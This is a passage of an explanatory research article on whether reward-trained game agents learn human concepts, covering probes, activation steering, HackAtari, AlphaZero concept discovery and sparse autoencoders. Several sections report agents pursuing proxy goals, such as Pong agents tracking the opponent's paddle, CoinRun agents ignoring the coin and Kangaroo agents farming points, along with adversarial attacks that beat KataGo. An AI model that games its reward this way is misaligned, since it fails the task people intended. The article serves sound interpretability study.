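| Botos and colleagues | 21 people learning new games | Object maps for reward-trained agents, text for language models | Yes, for the language models |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of controls. Cross and colleagues compared their DQN with one trained on another game, which had also learned from reward but had never seen screens from the game being studied. Their autoencoder had seen those screens, but they used only its final layer, while they used all four hidden layers of the DQN. When Paugam and colleagues compared equivalent layers of networks trained on the same frames, training with reward gave only a small advantage. Cross and colleagues' Atari study is therefore good evidence that a DQN contains information related to brain activity, but much weaker evidence that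 this information comes from training with reward.

Neither the language models nor the reward-trained agents in that study had to pick objects out of an image. The language models read text that already separated the objects, and the agents received a separate map for each type of object. The text therefore gave the language models less of an advantage than it might seem. Untrained language models of the same size read the same text, and the trained versions scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high, so neither the text nor the size of the models can explain the result without the training.

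The tests also differed in difficulty. The main test in the Super Mario Bros. study used new attempts at levels included in fitting the regression. Botos and colleagues always tested on levels left out of the fitting, and counted only what the network explained beyond button presses, the passage of time and the identity of the game. A reward-trained network could easily do fairly well on the first test and very poorly on the second.

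### What a correlation of 0.1 means

A correlation of 0.1 means that the predictions account for at most 1% of the variation in the signal. That is small, but much of an fMRI signal is noise that no model could predict. Researchers therefore estimate a *noise ceiling*, the highest score that a perfect model could reach. A correlation of 0.1 is half of what is possible if the ceiling for a region is 0.2, but only an eighth if the ceiling is 0.8.

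Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by repeating a stimulus and measuring how consistent the brain's response is. Lindsay and colleagues could do this because the mice had seen the same pictures many times, but people playing a game create their own stimuli. In the data that Botos and colleagues used, 14 of 21 players had made a unique sequence of moves by the fifth step of one game's first level. Even when one person repeats a level, they know more than they did the first time. The researchers recommend that future experiments have people replay levels they have already mastered, or watch recordings of their own games.

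Without a noise ceiling, researchers can't tell how brain-like a network is in absolute terms. They also can't conclude from a higher correlation with visual cortex than with frontal cortex that the network resembles visual cortex more, since the signal there may be cleaner. Comparing two networks on the same recordings from the same region is safer because the noise is the same for both.

If language models reach correlations of 0.07 to 0.10 in visual cortex, the highest correlation possible there must be at least that high. The reward-trained agents score below 0.015, no more than about a fifth of that maximum, so noisy data alone can't explain their low score. The score may still reflect how those particular agents were trained, and it doesn't show that they lacked any specific concept.

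### Looking for one concept in a geometry

Two agents can differ in their concepts and still get a perfect RSA score. One of the two Pong agents stores the heights of the ball and the paddle, and the other stores their sum and difference, so only the first has a separate feature for the ball. But RSA gives a score of exactly 1, because switching from one form to the other multiplies every distance between frames by the same amount, and the pairs of frames stay in the same order from closest to farthest.

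A missing concept may also barely affect the score. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 frames, and the agent fails to see the ball in the five where it is red. Only about 1% of the pairs of frames include one of those five, so the agent could get all of those pairs wrong and still have an excellent score. If the ball is white in every frame, the score contains no information about red balls.

A score for matching several labels at once is also ambiguous. The Pong labels that Cross and colleagues used combined the ball with both paddles, so a network could score fairly high by representing some of these well and others badly. The score also can't show whether the agent relies on the ball or on the opponent's paddle, which follows it. The researchers' analysis of individual filters is more informative because it measured information about the ball and the paddles separately.

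To test whether an agent represents a single concept, such as the ball's position, an experimenter can use frames in which the ball's position, the ball's colour and the position of the opponent's paddle all vary independently. If the agent's activity is similar whenever the ball is in the same place, regardless of its colour or the paddle's position, the agent represents the ball's position across those cases. Ordinary play produces few such frames, so the experimenter has to make them.

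## Testing whether the agent uses the concept

To establish that an agent acts on a concept, a researcher has to intervene by changing the agent's activations or the game it plays, then check whether its behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. Probes and comparisons with brains cannot establish this. The best evidence so far that a reward-trained agent uses a human concept comes from changing activations. Experiments that change the game have mostly found agents that rely on something other than the concept being tested.

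### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that learned from reward to play on an 8×8 board with four boxes. The agent has no separate model of the game to plan with, but it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move, which suggested that it used the extra time to plan.

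Each of the network's three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The researchers probed these numbers for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto this square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square.

Each concept labels a square up, down, left, right or never. Someone planning a route could draw the same directions as arrows on a picture of the board. Both concepts concern the future, so the researchers could label the squares only after the agent had finished the level.

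Their probes read the 32 numbers for a single square. The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, averaged over the five possible answers. For "up", this score combines how many of the probe's "up" answers are correct with how many of the real "up" squares it finds. In the final layer, the average was 0.85 for the agent's direction and 0.87 for the box's, compared with 0.23 and 0.25 for probes that read the square's raw contents. Reading a 3×3 patch instead of one square raised the raw-board scores to 0.46 and 0.52 and the network's scores to 0.90 and 0.94. An untrained network would have been a stricter control, but the concepts became readable mostly during the early part of training, so the network's design alone can't explain the scores.

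The researchers also tested whether the network represents the plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Probes that predicted the agent's move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better on the network than on the raw board, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. People can think about Sokoban in either way, but the probes could easily read only the map of arrows from this network.

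To write a concept into the network, Bush and colleagues reused the probes. Each answer has its own 32 weights, w, and its score for a square is w·g, where g is the square's activity. The researchers added the weights to the activity:

g′ = g + w, so w·g′ = w·g + |w|².

Since |w|² is always positive, the probe always gives that answer a higher score than before. The agent's behaviour may not change, because the network learned to play without the probe and could be using other information to choose its route.

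The main test used 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" onto the squares of the short route and an arrow onto the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random weights of about the same size.

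| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random weights also worked surprisingly often, and some sets worked far better than others. Almost any disturbance along the short route may sometimes make the agent leave it, so the success rates mean little without the random weights as a control.

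The detours could have another explanation. The agent never steps onto a wall, so the weights for "never" may partly mean "wall", and an agent that registered a wall across the short route would also go the long way round. A further experiment avoided this problem by using only arrows. In its levels, one box stands at the entrance to a corridor, right beside a target, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor for good. The agent solved none of the 200 levels unless it had extra time before moving. Writing in an arrow for its own later walk into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, enabled it to solve levels without the extra time. Arbitrary damage to a network could easily make an agent take a worse route, but is much less likely to help it solve a puzzle.

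The effect depended on the layer. At the second layer, the arrow for the agent worked very well, but the arrow for the box did no better than random weights. Yet the single-square probes predict the box's direction best at this layer, with an average score of 0.93. The layer with the best probe score is therefore not always the best place to change the agent's behavior.

This is stronger evidence than any probe score because the researchers chose a route in advance, wrote it into the agent using the human concept, and the agent usually followed it to the end of the level. A feature only correlated with the agent's plan would not have given them that control. Two of the four senses of a match, readout and use, are therefore well supported. There is less evidence for coverage, though the researchers give examples of the agent forming sensible plans with extra boxes, or when walls appeared or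 vanished during play.

The agent had some help in arriving at a human-like plan. Its input already listed what was on each square, and its memory had the same layout as the board, so it never had to discover objects or places from pixels. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues followed up by tracing the planning mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. They found that certain channels store the direction in which a box will move, and that certain connections extend a route square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

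### The Pong agent and its opponent's paddle

Researchers often use an importance map to check what an agent responds to. The map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice of action. For agents trained on Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles. The agents seem to be playing sensibly, since a person would also watch all three.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse and colleagues describe finding the problem by accident. They had built an agent that must choose its moves based on named objects and relations, and a person can read its decision process as a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the questions were mainly about the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent largely ignored the ball.

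This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the researchers found a correlation of 0.996 between the paddle's height and the ball's. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide. The opponent's paddle is a *shortcut*, meaning a cue that is correlated with reward in training but isn't what people take the task to be about.

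To find out whether ordinary deep agents used the same shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Agents that had played well then did about as well as random play. But as with the pigeons that lost the red overlay, the agents might have failed just because the screen looked unfamiliar.

A better test keeps the opponent visible but breaks the link between its paddle and the ball. Blüml and colleagues did this by editing the game's memory to hold the opponent's height fixed whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This should make the game easier, because the opponent is often out of position. But DQN's score dropped from 19 to −15, and four of the other five deep agents also went from winning to losing heavily. The exception was IMPALA, which has a larger network and learns from many games running in parallel. Its score fell only from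 9 to 6.

Neither the importance maps nor the RSA score that Cross and colleagues reported for Pong would have revealed this. All three objects affect the agent's activity, so both methods give a reassuring result.

Agents can earn a high reward in Pong without relying on the opponent's paddle. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects their agent could use, it scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and it could also play against an invisible opponent. Adding a reward for keeping the agent's paddle level with the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent. The ball provides enough information to play well, but ordinary training didn't favor using it over the opponent's paddle.

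### Games made easier

Pong might have been a special case, so Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered versions of 33 Atari games. Earlier tests had often made games harder, and an agent that fails a harder game may not be good enough at playing it. HackAtari mostly changes colours or makes the game easier. In one version of Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped.

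To check whether the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited people online and analysed the results of 128 of them, with at least eight for each of 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Scores rose sharply in 11 games and by less in two others, but fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

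IMPALA held up best among the deep agents, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. These are some of the scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, enemies and falling coconuts removed | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
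| Boxing, player's fighter coloured red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

Several differences between people and the agents make their results less directly comparable. The people were beginners with plenty of room to improve, while most of the agents started from high scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, DQN lost far more of its score than people did, but they ended up at about the same level. In Pong, DQN fell to −15, which is what people scored in the ordinary game. People played the original version for at least 25 minutes and could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered one, whereas the agents had finished learning. People also saw a description of the change before playing, such as "All cars are stopped."

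These differences make it hard to say how much better people adapt, but they don't explain why an agent that could cross a busy road scored zero when the traffic stopped. A person who could cross the busy road would also know how to cross it with the traffic stopped, even if they had never seen it that way.

Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels did better but still lost points, so separating out the objects does not ensure that an agent learns which facts about them matter. The concept-based agent that exposed the Pong shortcut lost less than 30% of its score in 9 of the 15 games. In Pong, the score of an agent that saw only the objects, with the rest of the screen masked out, fell only from 18 to 12 when the opponent stood still. Changes of colour hardly affected such agents, but changes to how a game plays often did. In Boxing, two agents with masked screens scored 94 and 96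 in the ordinary game, but −53 and −65 when the fighters swapped places.

A research group at TU Darmstadt summarizes its findings in a page titled *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*. The evidence supports this claim for most of the agents tested on Pong. For the other games, it shows only that the agents are brittle, because an agent can fail an easier game without having relied on a shortcut.

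### Earlier failures of the same kind

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far end, then moved the coin. The agents ran and jumped as skilfully as before, but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Throughout training, going to the end had earned the same reward as going to the coin. Delfosse and colleagues say the agents had learned a simpler side-goal.

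In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested people on a simple platform game, redrawn so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder, or so that players could not tell objects from background. The game worked exactly as before, but with enough of this information hidden, the time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. People therefore learn new games quickly partly because they already know what objects are and what they are for. An agent that starts from random connections lacks this knowledge, which may explain why agents fail quickly in HackAtari while people adapt quickly.

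The failures also occur in agents that play far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. A player in Go captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. A human expert could learn this method and use it without a computer's help.

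KataGo must represent something close to a human player's idea of a safe group, or it could not play so well. But that representation doesn't cover rings, which rarely come up in normal games, so KataGo misjudges them. This has been hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried training on such positions, running repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of network. Newly trained opponents beat all three defences, mostly with further versions of the ring.

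### Concept, perception or goal?

An agent may fail in an altered game for at least three reasons. It may use a different concept from the one people had in mind. It may have the right concept but fail to recognise examples of it in unfamiliar images. Or it may recognise everything but pursue a different goal from the intended one. The remedies differ, so a developer needs to know which problem caused the failure.

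For Pong, a simple measurement would help to separate the first two. Let b be the height at which the ball will reach the agent's side, o the height of the opponent's paddle, and p the height to which the agent moves its own. Then calculate

s = (p − b) / (o − b).

The value of s is 0 if the agent follows the ball and 1 if it follows the opponent. Suppose the ball will arrive at height 60, the opponent is at 140 and the agent moves to 132. Then s = (132 − 60)/(140 − 60) = 0.9, so the agent is following the opponent. An agent that could not interpret the screen would give values of s scattered across the range. Watching more ordinary games would not settle the question, because o and b are often so close together in ordinary play that s is close to 0/0. Unlike a falling score, which shows only that p was wrong, s shows the direction of the error.

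A researcher can also test whether unfamiliar images cause the failure by making a second change that looks just as strange but keeps the suspected cue, such as recolouring the opponent's paddle. If the agent still plays well after that change and fails only when the opponent stops following the ball, unfamiliar images are not the main cause.

Perception does seem to explain some of the agents' failures on HackAtari. In River Raid, a change of colours reduced one pixel-based agent's score from 16,186 to 368. An agent that used the same learning algorithm but saw only the objects, with the background masked out, scored 7,638, down from 7,948. The rules had not changed, so the first agent evidently depended on how the screen looked. In Boxing, the pixel-based agent fell from 99 to −1 when its fighter turned red, while one that saw only the outlines of objects stayed at 96.

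Even here, perception and concept are hard to separate completely. The Boxing agent may have failed to recognise its fighter, or its category may have been "the white fighter" from the start. The same ambiguity applies to the Pong agent that loses a red ball. A developer could fix either problem by varying the colours in training, so telling them apart matters less than telling a problem with perception from a problem with goals.

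A probe can provide further evidence if the researcher trains it on frames in which the ball and the opponent's paddle move independently. If the probe can still predict the ball's height when the opponent stands still, the network has the information and the agent isn't using it properly. Retraining only the last layer on altered games is a similar test. If the agent quickly recovers, its earlier layers probably contained the necessary information.

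An agent that has learned a different goal from the intended one usually pursues it competently. The CoinRun agents cleared every obstacle on the way to the end of the level, so they could see well enough. An agent with poor perception would have been more likely to fall into a pit.

In Kangaroo, a less obvious case, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents tend to stay there and punch. HackAtari's version removes the monkeys, so an agent that earned its points this way scores zero, but that isn't evidence that it can't recognise the joey. The concept-based agent receives the joey's position directly, and it too failed to complete the level at first. It learned to reach the joey after the researchers added a reward for moving towards it, so it had initially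 failed because it lacked an incentive to use the position.

Researchers can also change activations to study an agent's goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly steer the agent to other places by altering them. A missing representation of the cheese therefore doesn't explain why the agent sometimes passed it and went to the corner.

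A fourth possibility is that the agent sees correctly and has the intended goal but has never learned what to do in the new situation. The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man may be an example, since people did worse there too. Training the agent on a few other mazes and then testing it on one it has not seen would show whether it can learn a general skill.

Some failures don't yet fit any of these explanations. Blüml and colleagues tested the version of Freeway used in the human study and another that stops the cars at the edge. C51, a variant of DQN, scored 32 in the ordinary game, 34 with the cars at the edge and 0 in the human-study version. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 11 with the cars at the edge and 35 in the human-study version. Both agents had learned to cross the same road, and neither modified version had moving traffic to avoid. So neither agent decides when to step forward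 simply by whether a car is coming, and nobody has yet identified what each one relies on.

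## Finding features that have no human name

A probe can reveal what the two Freeway agents rely on only if someone guesses it first. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find a network's features without labels and interpret them afterwards, as McGrath and colleagues began to do with the recurring patterns in AlphaZero's activity.

### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. It defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represents it as a vector with one number for each unit in a layer of AlphaZero's network.

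Before each move, AlphaZero searches many possible continuations, or lines, and chooses one. The researchers recorded a layer's activity at each position on the chosen line, z⁺, and on a weaker line, z⁻. They assumed that AlphaZero chose its line because the line contains more of some concept. (It may instead contain less of something bad, in which case the inequality below is reversed.) To focus on advanced concepts, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

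They then looked for the v that minimises

Σᵢ |vᵢ|, such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Minimising the sum keeps v sparse, as the penalty on large weights did for the AlphaZero probes. A working version must also require a margin between the two sides, because otherwise a vector of zeros would be a valid solution.

Suppose a layer has three units and each line is two moves long. Their activity is (4, 2, 5) then (5, 1, 6) on the chosen line, and (4, 3, 2) then (6, 1, 3) on the weaker one. Only the third unit is more active on the chosen line, by 3 at each move. With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (0, 0, ⅓), so the candidate concept is whatever the third unit tracks.

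AlphaZero's layers are so large that some vector will nearly always separate a handful of positions by chance. To reduce this problem, Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line of play with several weaker ones, then applied two filters.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether another network could learn them. For each vector, they found new positions where it also separated the chosen line from a weaker one. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained it to copy the finished version's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This version improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

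The second filter was novelty. The researchers found the main directions in which the network's activity varied across AlphaZero's games, and did the same for grandmasters' games. They then tried to rebuild v from k directions of each kind:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games).

They kept a vector only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

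The novelty score compares games, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters understand it but rarely play it because it seems too risky. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to show that a concept is new without describing it in words, which their method doesn't do.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any explanation or name for the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the version published in 2025,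 gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 25% of the puzzles before study and 47% afterwards. All four improved, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each player were equally likely to do better or worse.

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Since players solve whole numbers of puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three times its standard error, rather than the seven times implied by the reported figures, but it is still probably not just luck.

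It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned specific concepts or simply realised that the answers tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think that players this strong already look for unusual ideas. A control group of people who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle the question, but the researchers ran that control only with the student network. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so no concept was tested on more than one person. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

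One of the concepts shows how hard these ideas are to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king's position, then retreated it to the same square. That weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. The researchers suggest that the concept involves exploiting weaknesses while improving the placement of one's pieces, but they admit it isn't obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

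### Sparse autoencoders

Schut and colleagues' method finds only concepts that distinguish better lines of play from worse ones. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to list everything a layer represents.

One can't get such a list by examining units one at a time, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real* (2025) describes a proposed explanation called superposition, in which networks track more properties than they have units by giving each property its own direction. For example, two units in a Pong agent could track three properties using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit alone can't distinguish the second property from the third, because both directions have the same first value. But if the activity of both units is (−1, 1.74), it is twice the second direction, so the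 list for this moment is (0, 2, 0). This works only if few properties are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions. It turns the layer's activity h into a longer list of numbers f, none of them negative, and then rebuilds the activity from that list as ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ.

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second pushes most of the numbers in the list to zero, and λ sets how strongly. A person then looks at the situations in which each number is high and tries to name what those situations have in common. The name describes when the feature is on. To find out whether the agent uses the feature, researchers can fix it at a large value while the agent runs, which *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) calls steering.

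*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an agent that sorts nine objects into four buckets and has to infer which of two hidden rules applies. One rule sends circles to bucket 0 and squares to bucket 2, and the other sends circles to bucket 1 and squares to bucket 0. Stars and triangles also go to different buckets under the two rules. The agent learned to make valid moves by imitation and then improved through reward. To find the rule, it tries a move and changes its approach if the game rejects the move.

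The researchers looked for features that, when on, coincided with the agent choosing a particular shape or bucket at least 80% of the time. At least one such feature was on in 79% of the decisions about a given shape and in every decision about a given bucket. However, each shape or bucket had many such features, and each feature had its own false alarms. When at least one of a bucket's features was on, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time.

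One feature was active at the start of a game when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. It seems to mark a first guess, made before the agent knows the rule. A researcher probing for a list of shapes and buckets would probably have missed this feature, though it is easy to describe once found.

The study doesn't show whether the agent uses these features, because the researchers analysed only saved activity. They also trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's choices, which favours features related to actions. The search needed no labels, but its main score measured how well the features matched concepts chosen in advance, so a feature unlike any of those concepts could not have raised the score.

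### Thousands of features in a chess network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did. They used variants of sparse autoencoders that imitate what each of a layer's two parts computes, with 16,384 features per part. Three chess players rated the consistency of the situations that activated a feature on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the two parts averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for single units, so the method makes the network easier to interpret.

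The researchers also tested some of their feature names by writing a rule for each and measuring its precision and *recall*, which is how often the feature was on in cases that fit the rule.

| Name of feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Exchange of queens | 75% | 50% |
| Squares covered by the opponent's rook along a row | 99% | 24% |
| Check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 72% | 12% |
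| Squares of the same colour as the player's king | 100% | 9% |

Many of the names are much broader than the features. The last feature is active only for squares of the king's colour, but it is inactive for over 90% of them, so its name must leave out some other condition. Lin and colleagues think the network often divides a human category into several finer ones.

An earlier attempt to combine the two approaches was less successful. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained autoencoders on pairs of better and weaker lines in Leela. A classifier that used all the features to distinguish the two kinds of line had a precision of only 0.58. Some features had memorised particular lines, and the examples Poupart interpreted were hand-picked.

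### Sorting a Go agent's positions into groups

Another way to search without labels is to sort an agent's states into a fixed number of groups. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) did this with an agent trained by PPO to play Go on a 7×7 board. The k-means algorithm sorted positions into 64 groups by how similar the network's activity was. Pravetz then trained a new policy that received only each position's group number, and it still won 99% of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program.

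To test whether the groups affect play, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the group number of each with five others in turn. The new policy's chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. Because the group number was the policy's only information about the board, the move could stay the same only if both groups led to it. The test therefore shows that different groups often lead to different moves in the new policy, but not that the original agent, which saw the whole board, used these groups.

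A second test replaced the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever a position fell into a particular group. Group 47, the most common, covered 33% of positions, but random moves there reduced the win rate by only 9 percentage points. Group 16 covered 15% of positions, and random moves there reduced the win rate from 100% to 52%. An overseer who examined only the most common groups could therefore miss the one that matters most. For three groups, random moves improved the results.

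Group 16 may not be a stable concept, though. When Pravetz repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the groups overlapped only partly, with an agreement score of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. The opponent was also easy to exploit, since another agent whose network put every position into a single group still beat it 98% of the time.

The method failed in Breakout, where the score per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. The right move depends on how the ball is travelling, and the groups did not preserve that information. Groups that are tidy and easy to count can still leave out information the agent needs.

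### New, mixed or beyond us

An unnamed feature may be a concept that people lack but can learn. The grandmasters' results and the history of Go both give this some support. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites work by Shin and colleagues showing that human players improved after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by moving away from traditional strategies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, which is to teach people a machine's concept and then measure how accurately they predict it in new cases. Schut and colleagues instead measured whether players found AlphaZero's move, which someone might do without recognising the concept.

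Alternatively, the feature may be a mixture of familiar concepts. The Pong agent that stores the sum of the ball's height and the paddle's has a feature without an everyday name, but one sentence explains it. The "first guess" feature in the sorting game is another example. To check for a mixture, a researcher can try to predict the feature from known concepts:

feature ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

If a few terms predict a feature well in new positions, the feature is not mysterious. The number of terms has to be small because every feature of a chess position is some function of where the pieces are. The bishop and queen puzzles may well fit this description too, since Schut and colleagues remark that the strategies involved are individually known and that the surprise is in how AlphaZero combines them.

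The third possibility is a grouping that is useful to the agent but that people cannot grasp. Failing to name a feature does not establish this. A convincing study would have to show that changing the feature changes the agent's behaviour as predicted, and that no short combination of known concepts can replace it. Another network would also have to learn the feature from a set of examples, to show that the examples contain enough information. People would then have to fail to learn it from the same examples, even after long practice and several kinds of teaching, but succeed at learning a familiar concept taught in the same way.

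No study yet seems to have met all these conditions. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve come closest, since another network had learned them, but these five failures are not evidence that any concept is beyond human reach. Suppose studying each concept had raised a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%. With only four puzzles before and four after, the player would still show no improvement about a third of the time. We would then expect four or five such failures among 13 concepts, which is about as many as occurred.

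*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* describes the later layers of its chess network as "alien". Probes for human concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% accurate in later ones. Those concepts became harder to detect with probes, but the results don't show what replaced them or whether anyone could learn it. Lin and colleagues also found features in Leela that they could not interpret. They suggest several possible reasons, including errors in the method and people's limited understanding of the board.

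The third case remains plausible, because nothing in reward training favours features simple enough for a person to hold in mind. There may be no sharp line between what people can and can't grasp. In the experiments with striped discs, people could learn a category based on a mixture of stripe width and tilt, but more slowly than one based on a simple rule. Someone might likewise learn to recognise an agent's feature without being able to explain it or reason with it.

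### Plausible names for the wrong thing

Misleading feature names are so far a better documented problem than features that nobody can understand. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the cases in which it is most active. Tan and colleagues used the top 64 decisions, and Poupart used the top 16 positions. These are the clearest examples, so the name may not fit the many cases where the feature is only moderately active. If an overseer used Leela's "exchange of queens" feature as an alarm, about a quarter of the alarms would be false, and it would miss half of the exchanges.

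Even a name that accurately describes when a feature is on can give the wrong idea of what the feature does. Lin and colleagues examined a position where Leela could checkmate in one move but gave that move a probability of only 29%. One of Leela's features marks the player's own pawns, with 100% precision and recall. When the researchers switched this feature off at a single pawn, the probability of checkmate rose to 91%. The pawn had no apparent part in the checkmate but protected the queen, and further tests suggest that Leela was giving too much weight to defence. No one could have predicted from the name "own pawn" that the feature would make Leela less likely to play a winning move.

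Treating the name as a prediction is more reliable. Before looking at new cases, the researcher writes down when the feature should be on and what switching it on or off should do. The new cases should include some where the feature is only weakly active and some where it is off even though the name fits. This test would have shown that the king's-colour feature is off on nine of every ten squares its name covers.

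## Agents that start from human language

The leading agents of 2026 are language models that write code, browse the web and operate other software. Unlike DQN, they learn from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have features for "clean", "broken" or "checkmate". The question is whether reward creates new features or changes when the model uses existing ones.

### Text first, then reward

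During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. For each token, training reduces

loss = −log p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Predicting a story about washing up requires some way to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, because the person who wrote the story drew that distinction. The result of this stage is called a *base model*.

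Reward training comes next. For maths and programming, a computer program usually checks the model's answer and gives a reward of, say, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each gets a score of

A = (r − m) / σ,

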